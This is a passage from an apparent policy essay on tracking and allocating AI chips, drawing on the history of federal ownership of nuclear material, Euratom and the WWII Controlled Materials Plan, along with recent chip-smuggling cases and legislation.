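An inspector does not even have to look at every chip. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 are missing, the same 0.5% share as 25 kilograms of uranium out of 5,000. If the inspector picks 600 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance of finding at least one gap is

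1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

In the uranium example, a year's accounts revealed a theft of this relative size only about a third of the time.

The remaining problems come from owners who may lie, rather than from the measurements. Chips sit on circuit boards inside servers, so an inspector would probably read most of the serial numbers electronically, and a dishonest owner could fake the readings unless each chip proved its identity with a secret key. Owners could also swap chips between sites before an inspection, or sell working chips and report them as broken. If 5% of the chips in a 100,000-chip data centre fail each year, an owner could sell a thousand working chips and report them along with the 5,000 that failed. Regulators could prevent this by requiring owners to hand over the broken chips.

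Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a system along these lines in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and it would not require the government to own any chips. Sellers of high-end AI chips would need a licence that identified the buyer, and owners would have to report any later sale or move. Officials would inspect data centres without warning and verify that owners had scrapped their obsolete chips. Firmware, the software built into the hardware, could also help confirm the chips' location.

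Such a register would start with gaps because no government has a complete list of who holds the chips that companies have already sold. Nvidia knows its direct customers, but the chips may have changed hands several times since. In terms of the equation, the government would know the receipts fairly well but would have only a poor estimate of the opening stock.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

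A regulator can check a chip's location without visiting it, because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the computer measures how long the reply took. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

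*d* = 300*t* / 2 = 150*t* kilometres.

Suppose a computer in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets the answer in 4 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 600 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen in southern China, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds. The chip is usually much closer than the limit, since signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely run in a straight line.

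The test can prove that a chip is near but not that it is far away. A slow reply could mean that someone has taken the chip to China or that the network is congested, so regulators need trusted computers close to the data centres they want to check. Even then, the test may not be able to distinguish a chip at an authorised site from one just across a border.

Smugglers have simpler ways to defeat the test. They could disconnect the chip from the internet, and the regulator would get no reply and couldn't tell whether the chip was in China, in a warehouse or broken. The regulator could at least treat a long silence as grounds for an inspection, and that would be a much better lead than a vague shortage in the accounts. Smugglers who extracted the chip's secret key could instead leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer in its place.

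Nvidia already sells chips that support such checks. Its Fleet Intelligence system uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, and Nvidia made it compulsory for certain foreign cloud companies on 30 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The customer installs a program on its servers, and the program sends readings to a service Nvidia runs. On Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, the system can also verify cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will take effect or exactly how it will verify locations during audits.

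The system covers more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, according to the estimate Tavenner cites. A company that meant to smuggle its chips could also leave the program off them. Nvidia plans to inspect chips at customers' sites after delivery as well, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse.

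### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. If the bill becomes law, the Commerce Department would have to require, within a year, a security mechanism for advanced chips that are exported or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show, as reliably as is practicable, whether a chip had been diverted to a prohibited destination.

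The department could choose the method. The options include location signals, inspections and company statements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These methods differ greatly in strength. If the department settled for company statements, it would rely on the same presumption of honesty that failed the Atomic Energy Commission. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones, which might give a dishonest company time to hide the evidence. She has no legal training, but her objection is sound, because the 600-chip check works only if the owner can't prepare for it.

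The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not comment on his account, but its decision to impose Fleet Intelligence on customers suggests that at least a basic version is feasible.

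Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which removed the last objection among congressional leaders. Congress still had to pass the defence act, as it has every year for half a century, before the bill could become law.

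Even then, the tracking requirement would apply only to chips abroad. The government would learn little from it about data centres in the United States, where it would most need a register if it wanted to own or allocate domestic compute.

### How many chips go missing

Estimates of smuggling vary widely because nobody keeps a complete count. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with 140,000 as its middle figure. Tavenner's figure of 450,000 covers two years and falls within a similar range. Senator Mike Rounds's office says reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals worth more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The US government has approved some chip sales to China,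 so a chip there was not necessarily smuggled.

The Senate has passed a bill, sponsored by Rounds, that would give people who report smuggling 10 to 30% of any fine. Informants might reveal things that a location signal can't, such as who is secretly paying for a shipment. At Apollo, investigators could have learned far more from an informant than from another inventory.

Court cases give firmer evidence than estimates, but cover only a small part of the trade. In 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in a case about exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers in an American warehouse had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. A serial number on a label is lost when the label is removed, which is one reason to store a chip's identity in the hardware.

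Other cases were unproven when prosecutors announced them. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged a group with sending chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026 it charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. If prosecutors prove the second case, that conspiracy will have moved more than ten times as much as the one in Texas.

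### Megaspeed and Nvidia's chief executive

The most prominent case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that buys Nvidia's chips. It had no revenue in 2023 and more than $294 million in 2024, when its assets grew about 90-fold to almost $3 billion. Tom's Hardware reports that investigators are looking into its suspected role in smuggling $2 billion of chips to China. Megaspeed denies any illegal exports. Rapid growth is common in the AI industry and isn't evidence of smuggling by itself.

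In October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies suspected a former Megaspeed executive of passing information to Beijing, and that she had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. China denied trying to entrap him. Huang admitted being unfaithful to his wife, and resigned on 12 November after reports of a second affair, with an Nvidia executive who reported to him. According to the Associated Press's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, Nvidia said it had no reason to believe the relationship had compromised national security or its secrets. Megaspeed says the woman left the company in August 2025.

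Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the board said information from senior government officials had made it confident his return posed no risk to national security. President Trump had publicly called for Huang's return. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump also said that, according to the attorney general, officials had nothing to show that Huang had broken the law. This is Trump's account of an unpublished assessment, and it does not clear Megaspeed because it concerns Huang personally.

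Nvidia's internal investigation continued after Huang's return, and the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining whether the company had misled investors. Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls. By early December nobody had publicly proved either the smuggling or the spying.

Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to carry out what it calls a "comprehensive census" of its chips. An independent count could settle part of the case in a way that was never possible at Apollo. If 1,000 chips listed by serial number in Nvidia's delivery records were missing from Megaspeed's data centres, the company couldn't explain the gap as waste in the pipes. It would have to produce the chips, name the buyers or admit that it had lost them. A census by Megaspeed's own lawyers would be less convincing than one by government inspectors.

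But even a perfect count of the chips would not show whether Chinese companies had been renting them over the internet. The United States began to restrict this remote access in November 2026. To enforce the restrictions, officials need cloud companies' customer records as well as a list of chips, and a customer can conceal its identity by renting through a company registered in another country.

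## How federal ownership ended, 1954 to 1998

The 1946 Act kept electricity companies from owning nuclear power stations, because reactors make plutonium. In 1954 Congress let them own reactors under licence, but the fuel inside stayed federal property until Congress gave up title to it in 1964. The government still enriched all the country's uranium after that, and sold the enrichment business in 1998.

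### Private reactors, federal fuel

Section 52 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the 1946 rule that the United States owned all fissionable material, now called "special nuclear material", no matter who had made it. The stated reason was that federal title was "essential to the common defense and security". But section 41 now allowed private companies to own plants that made plutonium if the Commission licensed them.

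Eleven New England utilities formed the Yankee Atomic Electric Company that year. They finished their reactor at Rowe, Massachusetts, in 1960, according to the plant's website, Yankee Rowe. The company owned the reactor but not the uranium that fueled it or the plutonium it produced.

A utility leased its enriched uranium from the Commission and paid two charges. The use charge was a yearly percentage of the material's value, much like interest on a loan. The second charge covered the uranium-235 the reactor consumed and the lower enrichment of the uranium that remained. After the fuel came out of the reactor, a reprocessing plant separated the uranium from the plutonium, and both went back to the Commission.

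The Commission already owned the plutonium, but Congress required it to pay the producer a "fair price" based on what the material was worth to the government for its intended use. The Commission could also give some weight to the cost of production, and it could guarantee prices for up to seven years. Its first guaranteed prices were classified, presumably because outsiders would have learned something about the weapons programme from a price that reflected military value. In November 1956 it published a price of $12 per gram of plutonium metal for the year after June 1962, based on the metal's estimated value as reactor fuel.

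### The cost of one fuel load

The *Twenty-first Semiannual Report of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1957) lists the charges for uranium at each level of enrichment. A kilogram cost $375.50 at 3% and $220 at 2%. The richer uranium contained 50% more uranium-235 but cost 71% more, because it took more natural uranium and more separative work to make.

Suppose a utility leases 20 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3% for three years. It returns 19.7 tonnes enriched to 2%, along with 80 kilograms of plutonium. It pays an annual use charge of 4% of the fuel's average value, which was roughly the rate at the time.

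| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the uranium at the start | 20,000 kg × $375.50 | $7,510,000 |
| Value of the uranium returned | 19,700 kg × $220 | $4,334,000 |
| Charge for what the reactor used up | $7,510,000 − $4,334,000 | $3,176,000 |
| Use charge | 4% × $5,922,000 × 3 years | $710,640 |
| Payment for plutonium | 80,000 g × $12 | −$960,000 |
| Net cost to the utility | | $2,926,640 |

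The utility also had to pay for making the fuel rods, transporting them and reprocessing the spent fuel. Leasing was a security measure, but it also subsidized the utility, which did not have to raise the $7.5 million that the uranium was worth. If the utility had bought the uranium with money on which its investors expected 10% a year, financing would have cost it almost $1.8 million over the three years, about $1.1 million more than the use charge.

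The Commission applied the same schedule of charges to friendly countries. Its agreement with Japan (The World and Japan Database, 1961) defines the value of any material as the Commission's base charge times the quantity, even if the material does not meet the standard specifications.

### Why the Commission wanted to stop owning the fuel

Leasing was cheap for the government while there were only a few small reactors. In December 1963, a New Jersey utility announced that it had ordered a large nuclear station at Oyster Creek, which it expected to compete with coal. If other utilities followed, the government would have to finance all their fuel. A hundred loads like the one above would have tied up about $590 million at any time, and large reactors each needed several times as much uranium as that one load.

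A second problem was that Section 52 obliged the Commission to pay for all the plutonium that private reactors produced, whether or not it wanted more. In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson ordered a 25% cut in the production of enriched uranium and the closure of four of the government's own plutonium reactors. It made little sense to close those reactors and keep buying plutonium from utilities indefinitely.

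Federal ownership also left uranium miners without private customers. The Commission had let them sell to licensed buyers since 1958, but utilities had little reason to buy, because any uranium they bought became federal property once it was enriched, and the Commission would lease them enriched uranium at a low rate. Miners needed private customers more once the Commission began to cut its own purchases.

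The Commission proposed the change. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which handled nuclear legislation, held its first hearings on it in the summer of 1963, according to the catalogue entry for the committee's *Private ownership of special nuclear materials* (1963). By the second round of hearings, the plan was to make private ownership of nuclear fuel optional for a transition period and then mandatory, according to a Joint Committee press release (1964).

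### The Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act

*Public Law 88-489* (1964) repealed section 52 and ended any title that the government held "solely by virtue of" that section's first sentence. Because of the word "solely", the government kept most of what it had. It had made or bought its bombs, its stockpiles and the uranium it leased to utilities, so its ownership of them did not depend on section 52. It gave up its automatic claim to material that private companies made, such as the plutonium in a utility's reactor.

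Anyone who wanted to own, possess, transfer, import or export special nuclear material now needed a licence. An owner could sell the material only to another licensee. With the Commission's consent, an owner could also pledge it to a lender, which someone borrowing uranium from the government could not have done. The Commission could still seize any special nuclear material it needed, but it had to pay just compensation.

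Congress spread the transition over almost nine years.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 26 August 1964 | Federal title under section 52 ends; companies may own material under licence |
| 1 January 1969 | The Commission may enrich customers' uranium for a fee |
| 31 December 1970 | Last day for new leases to power reactors and for deliveries of plutonium at a guaranteed price |
| 30 June 1973 | Existing leases to power reactors end |

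For power reactors, Congress replaced a ban on private ownership of fuel with a ban on federal leasing. The leasing ban covered only reactors licensed to generate power, and the Commission could still lease or give material to other users. It was leasing uranium to Japan in 1970 (The World and Japan Database, 1970), and the federal government still owns the fuel in many university research reactors.

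### Enrichment for a fee

From 1969 a utility could buy natural uranium from a mill, send it to a federal plant and receive an equivalent amount of enriched uranium, since a diffusion plant mixes everyone's uranium together. The utility owned the uranium throughout and paid the Commission only for the separative work. The arrangement suited the Commission because cuts in military production had left its plants running at well under half their capacity.

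To keep domestic mines in business, Congress barred the Commission in the 1964 Act from enriching foreign uranium for use in American reactors. Any utility that wanted to own its fuel therefore had to buy American ore. *Public Law 90-191* (U.S. Congress, 1967) made clear that a power company could obtain fuel after 1970 either by buying it from the Commission or by paying for enrichment.

The fee was hard to set because nobody else in the country sold enrichment. The Commission began at $26 per SWU, then calculated a figure of $28.70 and in 1970 proposed $32. GAO found that the Commission's estimates of power, interest and other costs had all risen, and that the $32 included a 15% margin for contingencies. In 1975 the Energy Research and Development Administration, which had taken over the Commission's plants, calculated that a commercial firm would charge $76. GAO thought the assumptions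 behind this figure reasonable but added that other equally reasonable assumptions would support a higher or lower one.

The fuel load in the earlier example would need about 86,000 SWU if the plant left 0.2% uranium-235 in the tails. Enriching it would cost $2.2 million at $26 per SWU, $2.8 million at $32 and $6.5 million at $76. The customer would also have to supply about 110 tonnes of natural uranium.

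### The end of the enrichment monopoly

Section 41 of the 1954 Act allowed private production plants, including enrichment plants, under licence. The government's enrichment monopoly lasted anyway because the technology was secret and a diffusion plant cost hundreds of millions of dollars. President Richard Nixon said in November 1969 that the government should eventually sell its plants, but no sale followed.

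By the mid-1970s the plants had gone from having too much capacity to having too little. GAO reported in 1975 that the Commission could not meet demand and had been allocating enrichment contracts among its customers. President Gerald Ford wanted private companies to build the next plants. Robert Seamans, head of the agency that ran the existing ones, presented this programme to Congress (*Statement of Dr. Robert C. Seamans, Jr*, 1975), but Congress never passed the bill for it.

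Foreign customers who could not rely on American supply had good reason to look elsewhere. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had already founded Urenco, which used centrifuges, and a French-led group built a large diffusion plant. The US government was still the only enricher in the United States, but its diffusion plants used far more electricity than centrifuges. It had also signed long-term power contracts that were hard to leave. Section 161 of the Atomic Energy Act required its fees to recover its full costs. Montange's *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery* (1986) discusses this requirement.

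In 1992 Congress created the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a government-owned company that took over the enrichment business the next year. The U.S. Code's *United States Enrichment Corporation Privatization* defines the privatisation date as the day private investors own 100% of the company. That happened in July 1998, when the government sold all its shares on the stock market. The government received about $1.9 billion, including money the company borrowed. The sale did not include the plants at Paducah and Portsmouth, which USEC leased from the Department of Energy.

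USEC was also the government's agent for buying uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, which Russia diluted and USEC then sold to power stations. Joseph Stiglitz, who chaired Bill Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers until 1997, warned that a private company would have reason to buy as little of this uranium as it could, because every delivery competed with its own production. The purchases still continued to their planned end in 2013, by which time they had covered 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, but the company and the government had to renegotiate the terms before then.

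The company stopped enriching uranium at Portsmouth in 2001 and at Paducah in 2013, went bankrupt in 2014, and emerged that year as Centrus Energy. Centrus now runs a small group of centrifuges at Piketon, on the old Portsmouth site. In January 2026 the Department of Energy awarded $900 million each to the start-up General Matter, the French-owned company Orano and a Centrus subsidiary to build up American enrichment.

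The United States sold its enrichment business to private investors and now depends on Urenco's plant in New Mexico, the only large commercial enrichment plant in the country. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and two German utilities own the rest. The US government can't use the plant's output for its weapons or naval reactors, because Urenco's technology comes with a commitment to peaceful use.

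### Ownership without possession in Europe

Western Europe kept public title to fissile material but gave users almost all the other rights of ownership. Six countries signed the Euratom Treaty in 1957 to develop nuclear energy together. Under article 86, special fissile materials belong to Euratom itself, not its member states. Under article 87, whoever has properly acquired the materials has an unlimited right to use and consume them, subject to the treaty's rules on safeguards, health and supply.

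A utility in France or Germany therefore buys its enriched uranium, bears the loss if the price falls and sells any surplus. It pays the Community no use charge. The treaty requires an account of the value of the Community's property, but its entries cancel out. If a utility imports fuel worth €50 million, the account credits the utility with that amount because the Community now owns the fuel, and debits it the same amount because the utility keeps possession of it.

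The Community's real powers come from other articles. European inspectors can visit nuclear sites and check the accounts. The European Commission can punish a serious breach by putting a company under outside management for up to four months, or by withdrawing its nuclear material. The Euratom Supply Agency has the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts, although in practice utilities negotiate the terms and send the contract to the agency to sign.

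These powers also cover natural uranium, which the Community does not own. In the 1990s the Supply Agency restricted a German utility's purchase of natural uranium from the former Soviet Union, to keep Europe from depending too heavily on one source. The utility sued and lost. The agency could restrict the purchase through its power over contracts, so it did not need to own the uranium.

The Community does not own the most dangerous material. Article 86 gives it title only to material subject to Euratom safeguards, and those safeguards exclude material set aside for defence, so France's weapons plutonium has never belonged to the Community.

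The Community's title has had some legal effect. In 1978 the European Court of Justice ruled that member states could not join an international convention on protecting nuclear material without the Community, and Community ownership was one of its reasons. The ruling settled which public authority could make commitments about the material, but it did little to change how a power station handled its fuel.

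### Did federal title add to control?

The 1954 Act placed eight conditions on every licence for special nuclear material. The first kept title with the United States. Others barred the holder from using the material in a reactor except as the Act allowed, required compliance with safety standards, and limited distribution so that no user could build a weapon. In 1964 Congress deleted the first condition and kept the other seven. It also deleted its finding that federal title was essential to defence, and added a statement that the Commission's existing regulatory powers remained intact.

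Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, took the same view. He called compulsory federal ownership inappropriate for a growing civilian industry and promised that the government would keep the control it needed. Apollo is stronger evidence than a president's assurance. The government was paid for the missing uranium because it held title, but title did not prevent the loss. Better measurement, guards and surprise inspections would have helped, and a government can require all of these for material it does not own.

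The financial incentive to avoid losses did not depend on federal title either, because a company that lost uranium had to pay the government for it if it was leased, and lost the purchase price if the company owned it.

Those who think federal ownership mattered can reply that licensing worked after 1964 because it built on the earlier system of federal ownership. The Commission's written answers from 1966, published by the National Security Archive, support this view. The Commission was then drafting regulations to extend the "existing transfer and reporting requirements" for leased material to privately owned material. So it had first developed these rules for its own property, and was still adapting them more than a year after private ownership became legal. Lyall Johnson, a Commission official, also stresses in *AEC Regulation of Privately Owned Special Nuclear Material* (1966) that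 the 1964 Act changed much more than who could own the material.

In January 1969 the Commission also asked for heavier criminal penalties for unauthorised diversion, according to the record of a hearing before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The request might mean that the government's loss of title had left a gap in criminal law, or only that more material was now in private hands.

The reply is right about the history. By the time Congress allowed private ownership in 1964, the Commission had years of records and knew nearly every site that held enriched uranium, and staff at those sites were used to reporting what they received and shipped. A regulator starting that year with an industry that had always owned its material would have had a much harder job.

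It gives title too much credit, though, because the Commission knew where the enriched uranium was mainly from having produced it and shipped it to each customer. If the Commission had sold the uranium from the start and kept the delivery records, it would have known almost as much. It also remained the only domestic enricher long after 1964, so a utility that owned its uranium still had to have it enriched at a federal plant. Because the government gave up title but kept control of production, the end of section 52 is an imperfect test of licensing alone.

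Europe provides a second comparison, because the Community kept title to the kind of civilian material that American companies could own after 1964. Utilities in both places have operated under licences and inspections, and the difference in title has had little visible effect on how they keep their fuel. This evidence is weak, because serious diversions are rare and governments do not always disclose them, but it supports the same conclusion as the changes Congress made to the licence conditions.

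Federal title had one clear practical advantage, because the government could take its material back without buying it. After 1964, it would have had to pay up to $7.5 million to take the fuel load in the example. The government's other advantages came from having been the only supplier of the material, and no government supplies AI chips.

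## The Controlled Materials Plan: allocating metals without owning them

During the Second World War, the US government decided who could buy steel, copper and aluminium, but it did not need to own the metal. Private mills still sold to private manufacturers, but from 1943 the mills could fill an order only if it carried a government allotment. The government adopted this system, called the Controlled Materials Plan, after two earlier ones had broken down.

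### The failure of priority ratings

The government first tried to direct metal with priority ratings. Officials rated each contract by its importance to the war, and manufacturers had to fill higher-rated orders first. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how the ratings lost their meaning. Officials gave nearly every contract the top rating, A-1, so that nobody could blame them for delays. Contractors could rate their own orders to suppliers, and they chose A-1 too. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, and later added higher ones.

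A rating gave a customer a place in the queue but didn't entitle it to a set amount of metal. If a mill could roll 100 tons of steel a week and had top-rated orders for 150, the ratings didn't help it decide which 50 tons of orders to leave unfilled.

The armed services had also ordered more than the country could make. In January 1942 the War Production Board, the new civilian agency in charge of the war economy, added up their plans for the year and got about $60 billion, when the feasible amount was thought to be $40 billion. *Full Tide of War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's 1946 history of the wartime government, reports that dozens of production lines then stopped for short periods because materials ran out, and that some shipyards held steel they couldn't use for 18 months while the navy urgently needed escort vessels to fight submarines.

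The Board's first replacement was the Production Requirements Plan. Each factory reported its orders, its stocks and the materials it needed, and the Board told it how much it could buy. In October 1942 the plan became compulsory for about 10,000 large contractors. The reports exposed a lot of hoarded metal, but the Board had too few staff to judge so many factories one by one. The army also disliked having a civilian agency supply its contractors directly. Time magazine blamed red tape for the plan's failure.

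### How Eberstadt's plan worked

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker, joined the Board in September 1942 and announced the Controlled Materials Plan on 2 November. He borrowed ideas from Britain's steel allocation system and from the armed services, which wanted to receive a fixed share of each metal and distribute it themselves. The plan started in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, by which time Donald Nelson, the Board's chairman, had fired Eberstadt.

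The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) limited the system to carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminium, in listed shapes, though officials could add other materials. Each quarter went as follows:

1. Claimant agencies, such as the War Department, the Navy and the Office of Civilian Supply, told the Board how much of each metal their programmes needed. The plan began with seven claimants, and the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) counted fourteen that August.
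2. The Board's Requirements Committee divided the expected supply among them.
3. Each agency cut its programmes to fit its share, then divided the share among its main contractors. Every contractor received an allotment number, which worked like a ration ticket.
4. Contractors kept what they needed and passed the rest to their subcontractors, who did the same.
5. Each company put the number on its order to a mill. The mill shipped the metal and reported the shipment to the Board.

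Anyone who cheated risked a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. Companies whose products went to many kinds of customers could not easily trace each item to one agency, so they got their allotments directly from the Board.

### Steel for five landing craft

Suppose the mills expect to produce 1,000 tons of steel in a quarter.

| Claimant | Requested (tons) | Allotted (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Navy | 500 | 420 |
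| Army | 450 | 380 |
| Civilian supply | 300 | 200 |
| Total | 1,250 | 1,000 |

The navy had wanted seven landing craft from one shipyard. At 30 tons of steel each, they would take 210 tons. After the cut, the navy allots the yard 150 tons and reduces the order to five.

| Company | Steel per craft (tons) | Steel for five craft (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Shipyard | 20 | 100 |
| Ramp maker | 7 | 35 |
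| Forge that supplies the ramp maker | 3 | 15 |
| Total | 30 | 150 |

The yard passes 50 tons of its allotment to the ramp maker, which passes 15 to the forge. All three companies then have steel for exactly five craft. Under the Production Requirements Plan, the Board would have judged each factory separately. If it had given the yard steel for five hulls and the ramp maker steel for four ramps, the yard would have ended the quarter with 20 tons of steel tied up in a useless hull.

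In the fourth quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, 27.5% more than the expected supply of about 15.4 million. The Board allotted 16.9 million, still 10% more than the expected supply, apparently to keep pressure on the mills. This did less harm than it might have because agencies did not pass on everything they received. In the third quarter, they had passed on only 93% of their carbon steel allotments. At that rate, contractors in the fourth quarter would have held allotments for about 15.7 million tons, only 2 to 3% more than the mills expected to make.

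### How much credit the plan deserves

American munitions output rose from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943, in constant prices. In his influential 1951 history of the mobilisation, Eliot Janeway credited the Controlled Materials Plan with this increase, and most later historians praised the plan almost as highly. Rockoff admits that he once did too.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff revised the earlier account by using monthly figures. When the plan became compulsory in July 1943, munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. The economist Simon Kuznets's estimates, which adjust for inefficiency in new arms factories, show real war output growing only 2.3% between the second and fourth quarters of 1943. Statistical tests for changes in the trend show that growth sped up around January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. Growth in ammunition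 output sped up again in early 1943, but before the plan started.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff also doubt that metal was still very scarce. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel in March 1944, and each then fell because customers ordered less. Companies would hardly have let allotments go unused if metal had been desperately short. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think output rose mainly because factories begun earlier were finally ready, and they compare the mobilisation to the gold rush of 1849, in which nobody directed the miners.

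Their timing argument defeats Janeway's claim, since a plan cannot have caused growth that came before it. It is weaker against the more modest claim that the plan sent metal to the right products. The monthly index for ships, for example, combines landing craft with every other kind of vessel, so it would not show a useful shift from one to the other.

The planners had also cut their programmes before the plan took effect. On 12 November 1942 the army reduced its supply programme for that year from $40 billion to $31 billion. The Board's planners had just warned that the combined $115 billion programme for 1943 was impossible. Cuts like these probably did more to end the shortage than the allotment numbers did. The plan then made it harder for agencies to inflate their programmes again, because each had to fit its orders to a fixed share of metal.

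### Why three metals were almost enough

Nearly every weapon contained steel, copper or aluminium. An agency that received 15% less steel than it wanted had to order fewer tanks, so it needed fewer engines, less rubber and fewer workers. The Board could therefore restrain demand for thousands of other things without controlling them directly. It could also enforce the limits at the mills, which were far fewer than the tens of thousands of contractors they supplied.

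The Board still ran short of components. *Full Tide of War* explains that there might be enough steel in a quarter for all the ships on order but too few valves or motors to finish them. A valve maker with more top-rated orders than it could handle had to fill them in the order they arrived, so the navy might receive equipment for ships due a year later while the army waited for something urgent.

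Allocating metal was much easier than allocating the thousands of different parts that manufacturers made from it. The Board was already scheduling the production and delivery of a few scarce components, such as machine tools and compressors, and in February 1943 it extended this control to others. Customers needed its approval to order the scarcest ones. That June it asked companies to trace components for some military programmes up to the finished product. It made this compulsory in September but simplified it the following February because the paperwork had become unworkable.

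### From wartime allotments to the Defense Production Act

The Board's power to allocate came from the Second War Powers Act of 1942, which lapsed after the war. Congress restored it through the Defense Production Act in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began. In July 1951 the government revived the Controlled Materials Plan, covering the same metals. The Atomic Energy Commission was one of the claimants because it needed metal for its new plants. General allocation ended in 1953, but the government kept a smaller system for defence orders.

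The modern system is again a queue, in which defence agencies can rate an order DO or, for the most urgent programmes, DX. A company must normally accept a rated order and fill DX orders before DO orders, and DO orders before unrated ones. It then puts the same rating on its orders to suppliers. Suppose Nvidia can deliver 100,000 AI chips in a month and has sold them all. If the Defense Department places a rated order for 5,000, Nvidia has to delay some other customers' orders, but the rating doesn't determine who gets the remaining 95,000.

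The Act still allows the government to make that division. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that before interfering with civilian distribution, the President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without causing hardship in the civilian market. A President could plausibly make these findings during a severe chip shortage, but making them would be much harder if chips were plentiful and the aim was to slow AI development.

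Most of the Defense Production Act has an expiry date, which Congress has recently been extending by a few months at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that a December 2025 law moved the date from 30 January to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) contains the next extension, to 11 December. In early September, President Trump signed the stopgap funding act that included this extension, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the powers the act extended.

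At the start of December 2026, the Act was in force, but the power to allocate would lapse on the 11th unless Congress extended it again. A few sections have no expiry date, including one that bars the President from using the Act to control prices without Congress's approval.

A House bill would extend the Act to September 2031 and limit priority orders and allocation to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August. The new limit might not restrict a President much, because he can declare a national emergency himself.

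### The Act and AI companies

In October 2023, President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act's power to survey industry. He ordered AI developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations, and owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations. He did not use the Act to allocate chips. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to force the company to comply under the Defense Production Act or to declare it a risk to the military's supply chain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. When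 the deadline passed, Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation.

A priority order might not have worked. The rules let a company reject a rated order for something it doesn't supply, or from a customer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never offered Claude without those restrictions. The government could have replied that it wanted the same model and that a ban on certain military uses is not an ordinary commercial term. The dispute was about what the military could do with a model, so an allotment of chips would not have settled it.

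The President has also invoked a gentler part of the Defense Production Act, its section on voluntary agreements, so that arms companies could discuss supply problems with each other, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. That section gives participants some protection from antitrust law and does not expire. AI companies might be able to use the section to share scarce computing capacity, or to agree on limits to its growth, if the government sponsored the agreement.

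### Which inputs would play the part of the metals

Making and running an AI chip requires at least four scarce things: processors printed on advanced silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory, packaging that joins the two into one unit, and electricity to run that unit in a data centre. High-bandwidth memory, which is made in different factories from the processors, consists of stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly.

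The scarcest of these sets the limit on the number of working chips. If *S* is the supply of an input and *a* is the amount that one chip needs, then

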